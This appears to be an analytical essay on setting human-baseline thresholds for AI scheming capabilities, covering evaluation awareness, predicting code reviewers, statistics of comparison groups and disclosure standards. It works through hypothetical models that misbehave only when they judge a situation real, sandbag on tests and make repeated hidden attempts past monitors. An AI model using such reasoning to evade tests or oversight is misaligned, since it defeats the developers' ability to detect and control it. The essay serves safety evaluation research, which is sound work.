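Li, Xu and colleagues report that even the lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition and 50.6% on self-awareness. These gaps are weaker evidence of human self-knowledge than they appear, because the metacognition score includes a questionnaire on which people rate themselves, so those who overestimate their insight can gain points. The self-awareness score includes recognizing one's own writing, for which the researchers simply assigned people 100%.

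The parallel is also narrow, because a person or model could be good at judging which physics questions they can answer but bad at judging whether they can deceive a reviewer. A closer test would ask a model to predict which of its hidden changes would get past a reviewer, then check those predictions. People who test companies' security for a living could make the same predictions about their own attempts. Laypeople would be a poor comparison because most have never tried anything similar.

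### What pilots know about their situation

The term "situation awareness" has a longer history in aviation, where it means noticing what is happening around the aircraft, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. To test it, researchers often freeze a flight simulator without warning, blank the displays and ask the pilot about altitude, nearby traffic and what is about to happen. They can check every answer against the simulator's records.

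An experienced pilot should generally judge an aircraft's situation better than a student pilot, because experience shows which instrument readings matter and what usually follows from them. This is a good reason to choose a reference population that knows the setting. For an AI deployed as a coding agent, it favors engineers who work with such agents over people with strong general reasoning.

Pilots in a simulator know that they are in a simulator. A test of their awareness there measures how well they follow the simulated flight. It doesn't measure evaluation awareness, which would require testing whether they can tell if the flight is real.

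### Setting a threshold without people

Testers can avoid all of these mismatches by asking what a model would need to know to succeed at something dangerous. Google DeepMind defines stealth and situational awareness this way, but doesn't specify how much is enough. For evaluation awareness, testers can set that threshold with a simple calculation.

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it believes it is in real use, and that it mistakes 1% of tests for real use. If a developer runs 300 independent tests, the chance that the model gets through all of them without misbehaving is

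0.99^300 ≈ 5%

The AI could mistake at most about 0.23% of tests for real use and still have an even chance. The developer could use that error rate as a threshold. Security staff could help decide how many tests to run and which kinds of misbehavior the monitors would catch.

The calculation assumes that the model misbehaves whenever it classifies a situation as real. A more patient model could misbehave only in the few situations it can identify as real with near certainty. It could pass all 300 tests even if it were mediocre overall at telling tests from real situations, and an average measure such as AUROC might not reveal the danger. For such a model, the tester should measure how many real situations it can identify while almost never mistaking a test for one. People could be measured this way too, but the threshold would still come from the number of tests the model has to pass.

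## How far does a threshold move when the group or the conditions change?

A threshold can move far enough to change whether the same AI passes. In the two-player guessing game, where the lower number wins and 0 can therefore never lose, the share of university students who name 0 ranges from about 10% to 74% across experiments. The choice of statistic can matter more than the choice of group, and in a small sample one person's answer can change the result.

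### One model against several groups

Suppose a model plays the two-player game 100 times and names 0 in 25 of them. *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2007) reports that 13 of 132 first-year students, about 10%, named 0 on their first try. Trencsenyi and colleagues put the share among professionals at 36%, or about 47 of 130. The model would therefore score above the students and below the professionals.

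Each share has a margin of error. The intervals below use Wilson's formula, a standard method for percentages from modest samples.

| Player | Named 0 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year students | 13 of 132 | 9.8% | 6% to 16% |
| Model (invented result) | 25 of 100 | 25% | 18% to 34% |
| Professionals | about 47 of 130 | 36% | 28% to 45% |

The model leads the students by 15 points, with an interval from 5 to 25, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. It trails the professionals by 11 points, but that interval runs from −1 to 23, so the data don't quite show that the professionals are better. The gap would narrowly reach statistical significance if 38% of the professionals had named 0, the figure Trencsenyi and colleagues give in their other paper. That would take only two or three more people.

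A tester can narrow the interval by running the model more often, but only up to a point. If the model still named 0 in 25% of 1,000 runs, the interval for the gap would be about 2 to 20 points. The sample of 130 professionals alone contributes a margin of about 8 points, which more model runs can't reduce.

The runs also differ from the people in a way that the table hides. Each student played the first round once, while the 100 runs all come from a single test-taker. This matters as soon as the test has more than one question. Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play two versions of the two-player game, one with a multiplier of 2/3 and one with 1/2. Six students (8.3%) named 0 in both, and another ten named it in only one, so 22.2% named it at least once. If the model has a 25% chance of naming 0 in each game, independently, its results are

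at least one 0: 1 − 0.75² = 43.8%

0 in both games: 0.25² = 6.3%

The model is far ahead of the students under the first rule and slightly behind under the second, stricter rule. This is because students who found the answer once often found it again, whereas the model starts afresh each time. The gap under the stricter rule is well within the margin of error for 72 students, but a tester who wants to know whether an AI understands the game should still prefer that rule.

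Barak and Costa-Gomes used a third rule to identify students with high strategic ability. These students had to name 0 at least once, give the best reply to a list of known guesses, and make a choice that fit their own predictions about other players. Twelve students (16.7%) qualified. The share of "strategic" students in the same room is 8%, 17% or 22%, depending on the definition.

### The same game under other conditions

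Grosskopf and Nagel had the 132 students play ten rounds with the same partner. After each round, some students saw their partner's number, some learned only whether they had won, and some got no feedback. The table adds results from three other experiments.

| People | Conditions | Share who named 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First-year students | First round | 9.8% |
| First-year students | Tenth round, no feedback | 25.0% |
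| First-year students | Tenth round, told whether they won | 26.1% |
| First-year students | Tenth round, shown the partner's number | 73.5% |
| Professionals | Ordinary version | 36% |
| Students, 65% of them engineers | First round, multiplier of 1/2 | 45.6% |
| Five-year-olds | Picture version, first try | 17.9% |
| Ten-year-olds | Picture version, first try | 61.4% |

A model that names 0 in 25% of games beats two of these eight baselines and ties with a third. The first four rows come from the same pool of students, yet the threshold rises by more than 60 points from the first to the fourth.

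The 73.5% is 25 of 34 students, so its confidence interval runs from 57% to 85%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the students played in 17 fixed pairs and partners influenced each other. Some students probably copied a good move without understanding it. In 12 of the 18 cases where a losing player switched to 0, the partner had just named 0. A threshold based on the tenth round would therefore reflect imitation as well as reasoning.

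The engineers' result comes from *Asymmetric guessing games*, which compares its 45.6% with the 9.85% in the earlier experiment. It suggests that the simpler multiplier and the students' backgrounds could explain the gap, though engineers in its own sample were not significantly more likely to name 0. These students did better than the professionals in the other experiment. A developer who promised to add safeguards once a model "outperforms students" could use either figure as the threshold and still keep the promise.

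The children, who were studied in *The evolution of choice and learning in the two-person beauty contest game* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2020), played a graphical version that required no calculation, and the share choosing the equilibrium leveled off after age ten. The pictures probably made the rules easier to grasp, as a familiar context did in the experiments by Chou and colleagues, so the result isn't good evidence that ten-year-olds are better strategists than people who attend conferences on decision-making.

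### An invented example with two groups

Real experiments usually differ in several ways at once, so invented numbers show the effect of each choice more clearly. Suppose that laypeople average 60 on a test of strategic reasoning with a standard deviation of 15, and professionals average 72 with a standard deviation of 10. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve,

threshold = mean + z × standard deviation

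where z is 0 for the median, 1.28 for the 90th percentile, 1.645 for the 95th and 2.33 for the 99th.

Suppose also that the laypeople received a flat fee, and that paying them for correct answers would raise their mean by 0.3 standard deviations, or 4.5 points. This effect is invented too. In real experiments, better pay has raised averages by between almost nothing and about 50%.

| Statistic | Laypeople | Better-paid laypeople | Professionals |
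|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 60.0 | 64.5 | 72.0 |
| 90th percentile | 79.2 | 83.7 | 84.8 |
| 95th percentile | 84.7 | 89.2 | 88.4 |
| 99th percentile | 94.9 | 99.4 | 95.3 |

The 95th percentile of laypeople, 84.7, is almost 13 points above the median professional. Replacing laypeople with professionals raises the median by 12 points, but moving from the median to the 95th percentile of laypeople raises the threshold by about 25, so in this example a policy that specifies the group but not the statistic omits the more important choice.

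The difference between the groups also shrinks toward the top, from 12 points at the median to less than half a point at the 99th percentile. Laypeople have a lower mean but vary more, so a few of them score very high. The two curves of percentiles meet where

60 + 15z = 72 + 10z

which gives z = 2.4, a score of 96 and roughly the 99.2nd percentile. Beyond that point, the threshold based on laypeople is the harder one to cross. On a real test with a maximum of 100, scores would bunch up near the top, so the last row of the table is the least realistic.

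If the spread of scores stays the same, better pay pushes the laypeople's 95th percentile above the professionals'. But higher pay often narrows the spread. If the standard deviation fell from 15 to 12.3, the 95th percentile would stay at about 84.7 even if the mean rose by 4.5 points. A tester who looked only at the 95th percentile would wrongly conclude that pay had no effect.

An AI that scores 80 would pass four of the twelve thresholds in the table: all three medians and the 90th percentile for laypeople paid a flat fee. A developer could accurately describe it as better than the typical professional or as worse than one in eleven laypeople.

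### How many people does a high percentile require?

Testers who can recruit only a few people often compare the AI with the best of them. The best of a small group is a poor substitute for a high percentile. By definition, a randomly chosen person scores below the population's 95th percentile with probability 0.95. If a tester picks n people independently, all of them score below it with probability 0.95^n, so

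chance that the best of n people exceeds the 95th percentile = 1 − 0.95^n

A random sample of ten people has a 40% chance of including at least one person above the population's 95th percentile. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 people, because 0.95^n must be at most 0.05 and ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4. For the 99th percentile, it takes 299 people.

The next table adds the average score of the best person, using the invented groups from before the change in pay.

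| People tested | Chance that the best exceeds the 95th percentile | Expected best layperson | Expected best professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 72.7 | 80.5 |
| 10 | 40% | 83.1 | 87.4 |
| 59 | 95% | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| 100 | 99% | 97.6 | 97.1 |

When the threshold is the best score in a group, the group's size can matter more than its members' expertise. The best of 59 laypeople would beat the best of ten professionals by about 7 points on average, although a typical professional is 12 points better than a typical layperson. An AI that beat the best of ten negotiators therefore isn't necessarily stronger than one that lost to the best of 100 crowdworkers.

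When the threshold is the group's top score, sample size also affects when safeguards apply. If a developer wants the threshold at the 95th percentile, the top score among ten people will probably be too low and trigger safeguards too early, while the top score among 100 people will almost certainly be too high and trigger them too late. Larger samples make most estimates more accurate, but they also tend to raise the top score, which makes it easier for a dangerous model to stay below the threshold.

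The tester could estimate the 95th percentile from the whole sample instead. This removes the drift but still requires many people, because only about five in every hundred score above that point. With 100 laypeople from the invented group, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points for the mean and 6 for the 95th percentile. Reducing the percentile's margin to 2 points would take about 1,000 people. The tester could use fewer people by assuming a bell curve and calculating the percentile from the mean and standard deviation, but that estimate is accurate only if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Guessing-game scores don't, because they have spikes at particular numbers.

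Percentiles are even more fragile when each person either succeeds or fails, because one person can move the threshold from the lowest possible score to the highest. In the first round of Grosskopf and Nagel's experiment, 119 of the 132 students (90.2%) failed to name 0. The student at the 90th percentile therefore failed, and any AI would match that score. If one more student had named 0, the failure rate would have been 89.4%, the student at the 90th percentile would have succeeded, and only an AI that named 0 would have matched.

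### Human groups on a scale for AI models

Thresholds can also move in time, since AI models pass weaker groups of people earlier. In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimated how much earlier by placing groups of people on a scale designed for AI models. The scale comes from the "Rosetta Stone", a framework by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. In simplified form,

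expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

so a model gets 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and more on easier ones. Because all benchmarks share the scale, researchers can compare models that took different tests. The lab took published human scores on these benchmarks and treated each group of people as if it were another model.

| Group | Estimated capability | When leading AI models reached it |
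|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet, with GPT-5 at 2.81 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

On this scale, the choice of group moves the crossing date by almost five years. Skilled generalists are about as far above average humans as domain experts are above skilled generalists, and top performers are two points above domain experts. The distance from average humans to top performers, divided by that time, gives a rate of about 0.8 points a year. At that rate, replacing single experts with committees, which are 0.43 points higher, would delay a crossing by about six months.

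The forecast extends the trend of the three leading models at each date in a straight line, and its 95% interval runs from May 2027 to March 2028. This ten-month interval is narrow given that the group's data come from only two people. One is the top player on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken, and the other is a mathematician with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the other groups have only two to four scores each.

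Some of those scores are also hard to compare with the models' scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the lab compares models tested on the hardest level with people who did problems from all levels, which probably makes the people look more capable than they are. One of the two scores for expert committees, 79.6% on a finance benchmark, is the rate at which experts agreed with each other. The other, 35% on the difficult mathematics test FrontierMath, counts every problem solved by at least one of several teams.

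A commenter on the lab's post objected that AI clearly hasn't overtaken average people, skilled generalists or experts, because employers still hire them. The lab replied that its claim covers only accuracy on closed-ended benchmark tasks, where real experts with limited time did worse than the leading models. That is a fair defense of the numbers, but labels such as "domain expert level" encourage readers to think the claim is broader, and a safety policy that used them would cause the same confusion.

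### Why easy tasks put average people above experts

In its main analysis, the lab left out eight of the 38 benchmarks because people find them easy and AI models have done poorly on them. When it included them, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

The reason is that difficulty on this scale mostly means difficulty for AI. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a test of common sense on which models had long struggled. Suppose that the models' results put its difficulty at 3, and the difficulty of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, at 2. Solving the simplified formula for capability gives

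average humans: 3 + ln(0.837 / 0.163) = 4.6

domain experts: 2 + ln(0.812 / 0.188) = 3.5

where 81.2% is the experts' score on GPQA Diamond. The difficulties are invented, but the mechanism is the one the lab describes. Average people get a great deal of credit for tasks that hardly any of them find hard. The experts mostly took difficult science tests, where they lost points, and got no credit for common-sense questions that nobody asked them.

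Scores for average people on the hard tests would correct this, but the lab had none. When it filled the gaps with estimates, most expert groups moved back above average humans, but average humans still ranked too high. A mixed test of scheming-related abilities could have the same problem if laypeople took the social questions and engineers took the technical ones. Testers can compare the two groups only if both answer some of the same questions.

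### Four scales instead of one

A later version of the analysis, from the end of August 2026, scores every model and human group on four separate abilities. Each benchmark depends on these abilities in different proportions, so a group can be strong at abstract puzzles and weak at science without distorting the ranking. The easy tasks could therefore be included again.

| Ability | Leading models in late August 2026 | Forecast |
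|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Already crossed |
| Agentic capabilities, meaning long practical tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence, mostly abstract puzzles | Above average humans, below domain experts | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Older question-answering tests | Unclear, since nobody had run them on the newest models | None |

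The original forecast had models reaching the level of top performers in October 2027, but forecasts for separate abilities give dates about two years apart. In scientific knowledge, the models had probably passed every group more than a year before the original date (estimated probability 85% to 95%). In abstract puzzles, they would reach the top performers months after it. A threshold of "top human level" is therefore incomplete without a specified ability.

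The new version depends more on assumptions about people. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, which is too few to determine a single answer. The researchers therefore assumed, rather than found, that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and that committees are at least as good as their members. These assumptions are sensible for science questions but would be risky for strategic reasoning, since intelligence officers chose less consistently than students in the framing experiment.

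The results also depend on which solution the estimation reaches. Four of its ten runs fit the scores as well as the other six but placed the human groups differently. According to those four, the leading models would soon pass every human group on agentic tasks but were still below average humans on abstract puzzles. The other six put the models above average humans on those puzzles.

### Two scores for the same kind of expert

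The lab lists two scores for domain experts on GPQA Diamond. People who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field scored 81.2% in the study that introduced the test, while PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. A model that scored 75% would have beaten OpenAI's experts but not those in the original study. The choice of group no longer affects the verdict on the leading models, since the best had reached 94.6% by August 2026.

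Part of the gap may come from how the test's designers chose the questions. In the original study, people with PhDs in other fields scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score below chance makes sense if the designers preferred questions that these people had already got wrong. If they also preferred questions that their own experts had got right, the experts' 81.2% is too high, and a new group of experts would probably score lower.

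Labels can also change while the scores stay the same. The Olympiad medalist's 90% on MATH counted as a top performer's score in the first analysis and as a domain expert's in the later one. The label for an estimated 89.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, changed from "domain expert" to "top high-school student". Both changes are defensible, but a threshold defined only as "domain expert" would have moved with them, so it needs to specify the people's qualifications, the test and the score.

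These crossing dates don't apply to scheming, because the human scores behind both analyses come from tests of science, mathematics, software, general knowledge and puzzles. None of those tests requires predicting an opponent or recognizing a staged evaluation, and the gaps between human groups may be quite different for those abilities. In the wargame tests by Yin and colleagues, replacing novices with elite players as the comparison group would move a threshold for planning about six times as far as one for understanding the opponent.

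## Which group should set the threshold for a scheming scenario?

The best human comparison group is usually people who know the setting the AI works in, such as software engineers for a coding agent. Testing the dangerous task itself is even better when a developer can do it realistically.

Any argument for using a group's score as the threshold has three premises:

1. The scheme requires a certain level of some ability.
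2. The group has about that level.
3. The test measures the same ability in people and in the AI.

If all three are true, a model that scores clearly below the group can't carry out the scheme, and a model that matches the group might be able to.

Developers rely heavily on this kind of reasoning. Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk, because such a model shouldn't have the abilities that the harmful scenarios require. It assesses the risk that remains after safeguards only for models that reach a level. If a model can have those abilities without reaching a level, a dangerous model might not be assessed for that remaining risk.

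### Are the premises true?

A threat analysis can list the abilities a scheme seems to need, but an AI may succeed with different ones. Chess programs beat grandmasters by searching through far more moves, even though the grandmasters probably still had better intuition. Similarly, a model that is bad at imagining what a reviewer thinks might still predict the reviewer's decisions well if it has read thousands of earlier ones. Testers should therefore define the requirement as a result, such as predicting reviewers' decisions, rather than as a humanlike way of achieving it.

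The required level of skill also depends on the oversight. Ordinary skill may be enough to mislead one hurried reviewer but not several independent monitors. If a company cuts back on human review, scheming becomes easier, so the old threshold is too high.

Evaluators usually assume that a group has the required level of skill. Many security engineers, for example, have never tried to hide a change from a reviewer, though they may seem able to. A company could test this with an authorized exercise in which people try to get marked, harmless changes through a copy of its review process. If hardly anyone succeeds, a model could match the group's average score and still be unable to carry out the scheme.

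The premise about the test is the hardest to check. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well for people. The dog would score zero because it can't read, although it clearly has some intelligence. A test can also overestimate an AI model's ability if the model remembers the answers.

Evidence is mixed on whether people and models find the same things hard. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point to studies in which human and AI errors rise together, provided researchers have a good measure of difficulty, such as how long a task takes a person. They also cite early tests of theory of mind on which models seemed almost human, but later work showed that this ability was brittle.

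A further problem with tests for scheming is that a model with a hidden goal might have a reason to do badly, unlike a person who is paid for each correct answer. A low score is evidence of inability only if the testers have good reason to think the model was trying.

### How do exam boards decide what is good enough?

Educational testers distinguish two kinds of standard. A *norm-referenced* standard, such as "better than the median engineer", depends on how other people did. A *criterion-referenced* standard, such as getting through 300 safety tests without detection, depends only on what the test-taker must be able to do.

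Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced rules can give different results on the same exam. George, Haque and Oyebode (2006), in *Standard setting*, applied both to the results of 78 medical students on a 50-question psychiatry exam. The norm-referenced rule set the pass mark one standard deviation below the average, and 66 students passed, while all 78 passed under the criterion-referenced rule.

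Seven psychiatrists with teaching experience set the pass mark using a version of the *Angoff method*. They agreed on a description of a borderline student, someone as likely to pass as to fail. Each then estimated the probability that such a student would answer each question correctly. The pass mark was the average of all these estimates, 58%.

A criterion-referenced threshold seems better suited to safety, because what a model can do to a company's code doesn't depend on who took the test. Norm-referenced standards also shift when a different group takes the test. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, about exams for British physicians, notes that norm-referencing cannot cope with changes in the quality of candidates.

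But someone still has to choose the criterion, and reasonable methods give different results. Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, applied four methods to a test in which physical therapy students help a patient move in bed, and worked out how many of 92 earlier students would have passed under each.

| Method | How the judges set the pass mark | Pass mark | Earlier students who would pass |
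|---|---|---|---|
| Angoff | Estimate how a borderline student would do on each item | 67.8% | 91 |
| Patient safety | Set separate marks for safety items and other items | 85.0% and 66.1% | 89 |
| Contrasting groups | Find the score that best separates students they would pass from those they would fail | 83.3% | 66 |
| Borderline group | Average the scores of students they consider borderline | 86.1% | 56 |

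All the judges were experienced physical therapists who taught first-year students. Part of the disagreement arose because examiners' overall verdicts depended on safety. Students' scores on the safety items predicted whether examiners passed them, but their total scores had no statistically significant effect.

A panel could set a scheming threshold in the same way, by estimating how a model just capable of the scheme would do on each question. This would be harder than judging borderline students, whom examiners have at least taught. Even so, George and colleagues note that examiners often struggle to picture such a student. Panels also change their minds. In *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, a panel for the Korean medical licensing exam lowered its pass mark from 67.8% to 61.9% over five rounds. Recommendations for panel size range from 5 to 30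 judges, so a handful of a developer's own staff would be a weak basis for a threshold.

Romero and colleagues combine the two approaches. They first rate how much of each ability a question demands, using fixed descriptions, and then estimate what share of the world's population could answer it. The difficulty level is

level = −log_B(share of people who succeed)

With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in 10,000 can answer is at level 4. This scale would measure rare skill that a percentile based on 1,000 crowdworkers can't. For now, the human data come from school tests and similar sources, and a language model extrapolates them to the world population. There is no good reason to trust that extrapolation for skill at deception without data from people who have it.

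### The case for each group

One good reason to consider *laypeople* is that scheming may not require special skill. Ordinary people hide mistakes from their managers and sometimes get away with it. Laypeople are also easy to recruit in the numbers that percentiles require. But on a test that involves code, most would fail because they can't read it, so their scores wouldn't measure their ability to deceive. Current models would easily pass a threshold set this way, which would make it useless as a warning. Laypeople are still the right group when the scenario is an AI misleading ordinary users.

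*Domain experts* can understand the material, so their scores are more likely to reflect the ability being tested. The relevant domain is the one where the scheming would take place, which may differ from the subject of the test. For a model that writes software, an engineer whose work goes through code review is a better comparison than a game theorist, even if the test is a strategic game.

Developers already define some thresholds by profession. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, one level requires a model to help as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant." But experts in a field don't necessarily know how to deceive people in it. Engineers learn to write code that reviewers will understand, so they may score below the level the scheme requires.

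*Adversarial professionals*, such as people who test companies' security for a living, have practiced against opponents who try to stop them. A model that outperforms them on a realistic test is very probably capable of the scheme. Scoring below them is weak evidence that a model is safe, because it could be much worse than a leading security tester and still get past an average reviewer. The evidence that these professionals outperform other people depends heavily on the test.

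In a *task-based standard*, the developer runs the model against a copy of the real oversight, so nobody has to assume that people and models use the same ability. However, the result is less reliable if the copy is inaccurate, and a model that recognizes the exercise may behave differently. Somebody also has to decide how rare success must be, which again requires a panel of people and leads to disagreements among them.

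For a coding agent, the threshold should rest primarily on a task-based standard. Scores from engineers who know the setting should come second, to help interpret cheaper tests that the developer can run more often. Security professionals should help design the exercise because their skill is useful there, even if nobody uses their scores.

### What happens when the threshold is wrong?

Exam boards try to minimize two errors, which *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* calls "false competent" and "false incompetent". In medicine, passing an incompetent student is the error that endangers patients. For a scheming threshold, the dangerous error is the opposite one, treating a capable model as incapable. Setting the threshold too high causes this error and delays the warning.

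A threshold that is too low raises the alarm early. The developer may pay for safeguards that the model doesn't need yet, which is usually less harmful than a late alarm. But people learn to ignore a test that repeatedly gives false alarms. Once models far exceed the threshold, a developer may also reasonably stop using it. Unless someone has prepared a harder one, no test result will show when models become dangerous.

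A threshold can be low by accident. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, that a human sample without enough time, tools or incentives produces an artificially low baseline and may lead developers to overstate a model's risk.

Suppose engineers who make an effort score 70% on average on a yes-or-no test, with a standard deviation of 8 points, but a fifth of the sample guesses. The average falls to 66% and the median to about 67%, while the 25th percentile falls from 65% to about 58%. Depending on which of these sets the threshold, it drops by up to seven points, although nobody decided to make it more cautious. A developer that wants a cautious threshold should choose one openly and motivate the experts properly.

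The developer may want the opposite, since a higher threshold postpones expensive safeguards. It could choose an elite group, pay its members well and use the best score, and it could defend each choice separately. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts about such problems in 2024. Most agreed that companies shouldn't set thresholds alone and that conflicts of interest could influence the process. They also agreed that thresholds need a justification, but not on what would count as one.

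### Do early warnings and claims of inability need different groups?

The right comparison for a claim that a model can't carry out a scheme is with the least skilled people who could, because a less skilled model probably couldn't. Showing that a model *can* carry it out requires a comparison with people who succeed reliably.

An early warning has to go off before the model reaches the dangerous level. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds so that they flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may adjust them when progress speeds up. In simplified form,

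alert threshold = lowest dangerous score − expected gain before the next assessment

Testers can therefore use the same group for the alert and the claim of inability. They estimate the lowest dangerous score from people who can do the task, then set the alert below it by a buffer that depends on the pace of AI progress. Laypeople's score would be a suitable alert threshold only if it happened to fall the right distance below the lowest dangerous score.

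It is hard to show that a model can't do something. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that established evaluation methods can't provide high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks. OpenAI announced in 2026 that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level of its *Preparedness Framework*. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. Under the framework, models at the critical level need adequate safeguards even during development.

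Developers will probably reach a similar point with scheming, where they can no longer rule it out but cannot yet demonstrate it. Human scores will then no longer reassure anyone, but they can still help a company judge how skilled an adversary its oversight has to stop.

Strategic reasoning and situational awareness need different comparison groups. People whose work gets reviewed should set the threshold for predicting what reviewers will do, and AI engineers should set it for telling a test from real use.

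The two abilities also need separate thresholds, as the physical therapy test had separate marks for safety. A model that scores 95% on awareness and 30% on predicting reviewers has the same average as one that scores 62.5% on both, but the two models may pose very different risks. A weakness in one ability rules out the scheme only if strength in the other can't make up for it.

### Is human level the wrong standard?

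Critics of human comparisons argue that an AI doesn't need to be humanlike to be dangerous. Models are far better than people at some things and worse at others, so they can pose a threat before they match people overall. They can also be less capable than they look. For example, Go programs that beat the best players in the world later lost to amateurs who had learned to exploit a weakness.

This is a convincing objection to using a single human level for every ability. Romero and colleagues accept much of it but still want to use people as the reference. They argue that people have always based units of measurement on familiar comparisons, as with horsepower, and they propose a separate human scale for each ability. On their scales, current models are further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities.

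Speed and copying are harder to fit on such a scale. Suppose that one attempt at a scheme succeeds 1% of the time, for a person or a model. A person who tries once has a 1% chance. A model that makes 100 independent attempts has a chance of

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

In this example, the model is no more skilled than the person but much more dangerous. Its advantage shrinks if failed attempts alert the overseers. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of exposing the whole scheme, the model succeeds before it is exposed at most

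0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 17%

of the time, however many copies it runs. Human scores can still supply the skill per attempt, but the developer has to include the number of attempts and the chance of exposure in the threshold.

The usual alternative to a human baseline is to compare a model with other models. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model looks acceptable next to a slightly weaker one while the absolute level becomes dangerous. A human baseline avoids this problem because it stays fixed as models change.

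Companies also have long experience with dishonest employees, and use code review, access limits and audits to help stop them from doing damage. If a security team knows that a model matches a typical engineer at predicting what reviewers will do, it can start from these controls, then ask what changes when the insider works much faster and in many copies.

### One scenario from requirement to sample size

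For example, the coding agent trying to leave a hidden weakness in a company's software must be able to predict, among other things, which changes a reviewer will question. The numbers in this example are invented.

For the test, the company collects 200 harmless edits from its records. Reviewers had questioned half of them. People and the model predict whether reviewers had questioned each edit, so guessing scores 50%.

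The company recruits 100 software engineers who have had their own code reviewed for at least two years in similar settings. It excludes anyone who worked on the 200 edits.

The engineers see the same code, review guidelines and sample of earlier decisions as the model. They earn money for each correct prediction and may not use AI. At three minutes per edit, the test takes each engineer ten hours, so at $100 an hour the whole group costs about $100,000. The model gets the same amount of computation it would have in the real deployment.

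*The statistic.* The engineers also take part in the authorized exercise with harmless changes, and 40 of them succeed. These 40 average 74% on the prediction test, with a standard deviation of 7 points. If their scores follow a bell curve, the 10th percentile is

74 − 1.28 × 7 = 65

This figure is more useful than a percentile of all 100 engineers because it comes from people who have shown they can do the task. It is also less affected by unmotivated participants, since someone who makes no effort is unlikely to succeed.

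The margin of error for the 10th percentile is about 3 points with 40 successful engineers, and would be about 6 with only 10. Setting the threshold too high is the dangerous mistake, so the company uses the lower limit, 62%.

The model's score has a margin of error too, about 7 points for 200 edits. A model that scores 52% could have a true score of 59%, which is still below the threshold, so the company can claim that it lacks this ability. But a model that scores 57% could have a true score of 64%, which is above the threshold, so the company can't rule the ability out. With 800 edits, the margin would be about 3 points, and 57% would be low enough to rule it out. If new models typically gain 5 points between assessments, the alert threshold is 57%, so a model with that score would prompt a closer look with either number of edits.

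In this example, the alert threshold is only 7 points above guessing, which leaves little room for a warning. The engineers who succeeded also relied on other skills, so a model that is better at those might succeed with a lower prediction score. The company should therefore give the model the realistic exercise too.

### What should developers disclose?

Readers can judge such a threshold only if the developer describes how it obtained the human scores. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, academia, companies and civil society to draw up a list of what developers should report. The list covers only chemical and biological question sets, but they expect it to extend easily to areas such as cyber security. Most of it would also suit a test for scheming.

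When a developer uses a human baseline, they ask it to report:

- the number of people, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the AI's
- how much time they had and used, which tools they could use, and what motivated them
- any signs of poor motivation or of people not following the instructions

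If there is no human comparison group, the developer should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. McCaslin and colleagues give a fictional example in which eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. They also ask developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they committed to that interpretation before the test. These disclosures make it harder for developers to move the threshold after seeing the model's score.

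Publishing everything about a scheming test could reveal gaps in a company's monitoring or let future models learn the test in training. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing sensitive details about biological weapons to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing that body's statement. The same arrangement would work for scheming tests.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) was the first comparison of developers' reports with the standard. It covered the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report stated concretely which evidence would have led to a different conclusion about the model's capabilities,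 and this is the most important criterion for setting a threshold.

The Gemini report included no scores from human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published ones, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. One comparison was uneven, though, because a virology test required the experts to pick every correct answer and the model to choose only one. A difference like this lowers the human baseline, and readers can't allow for it unless they know about it.

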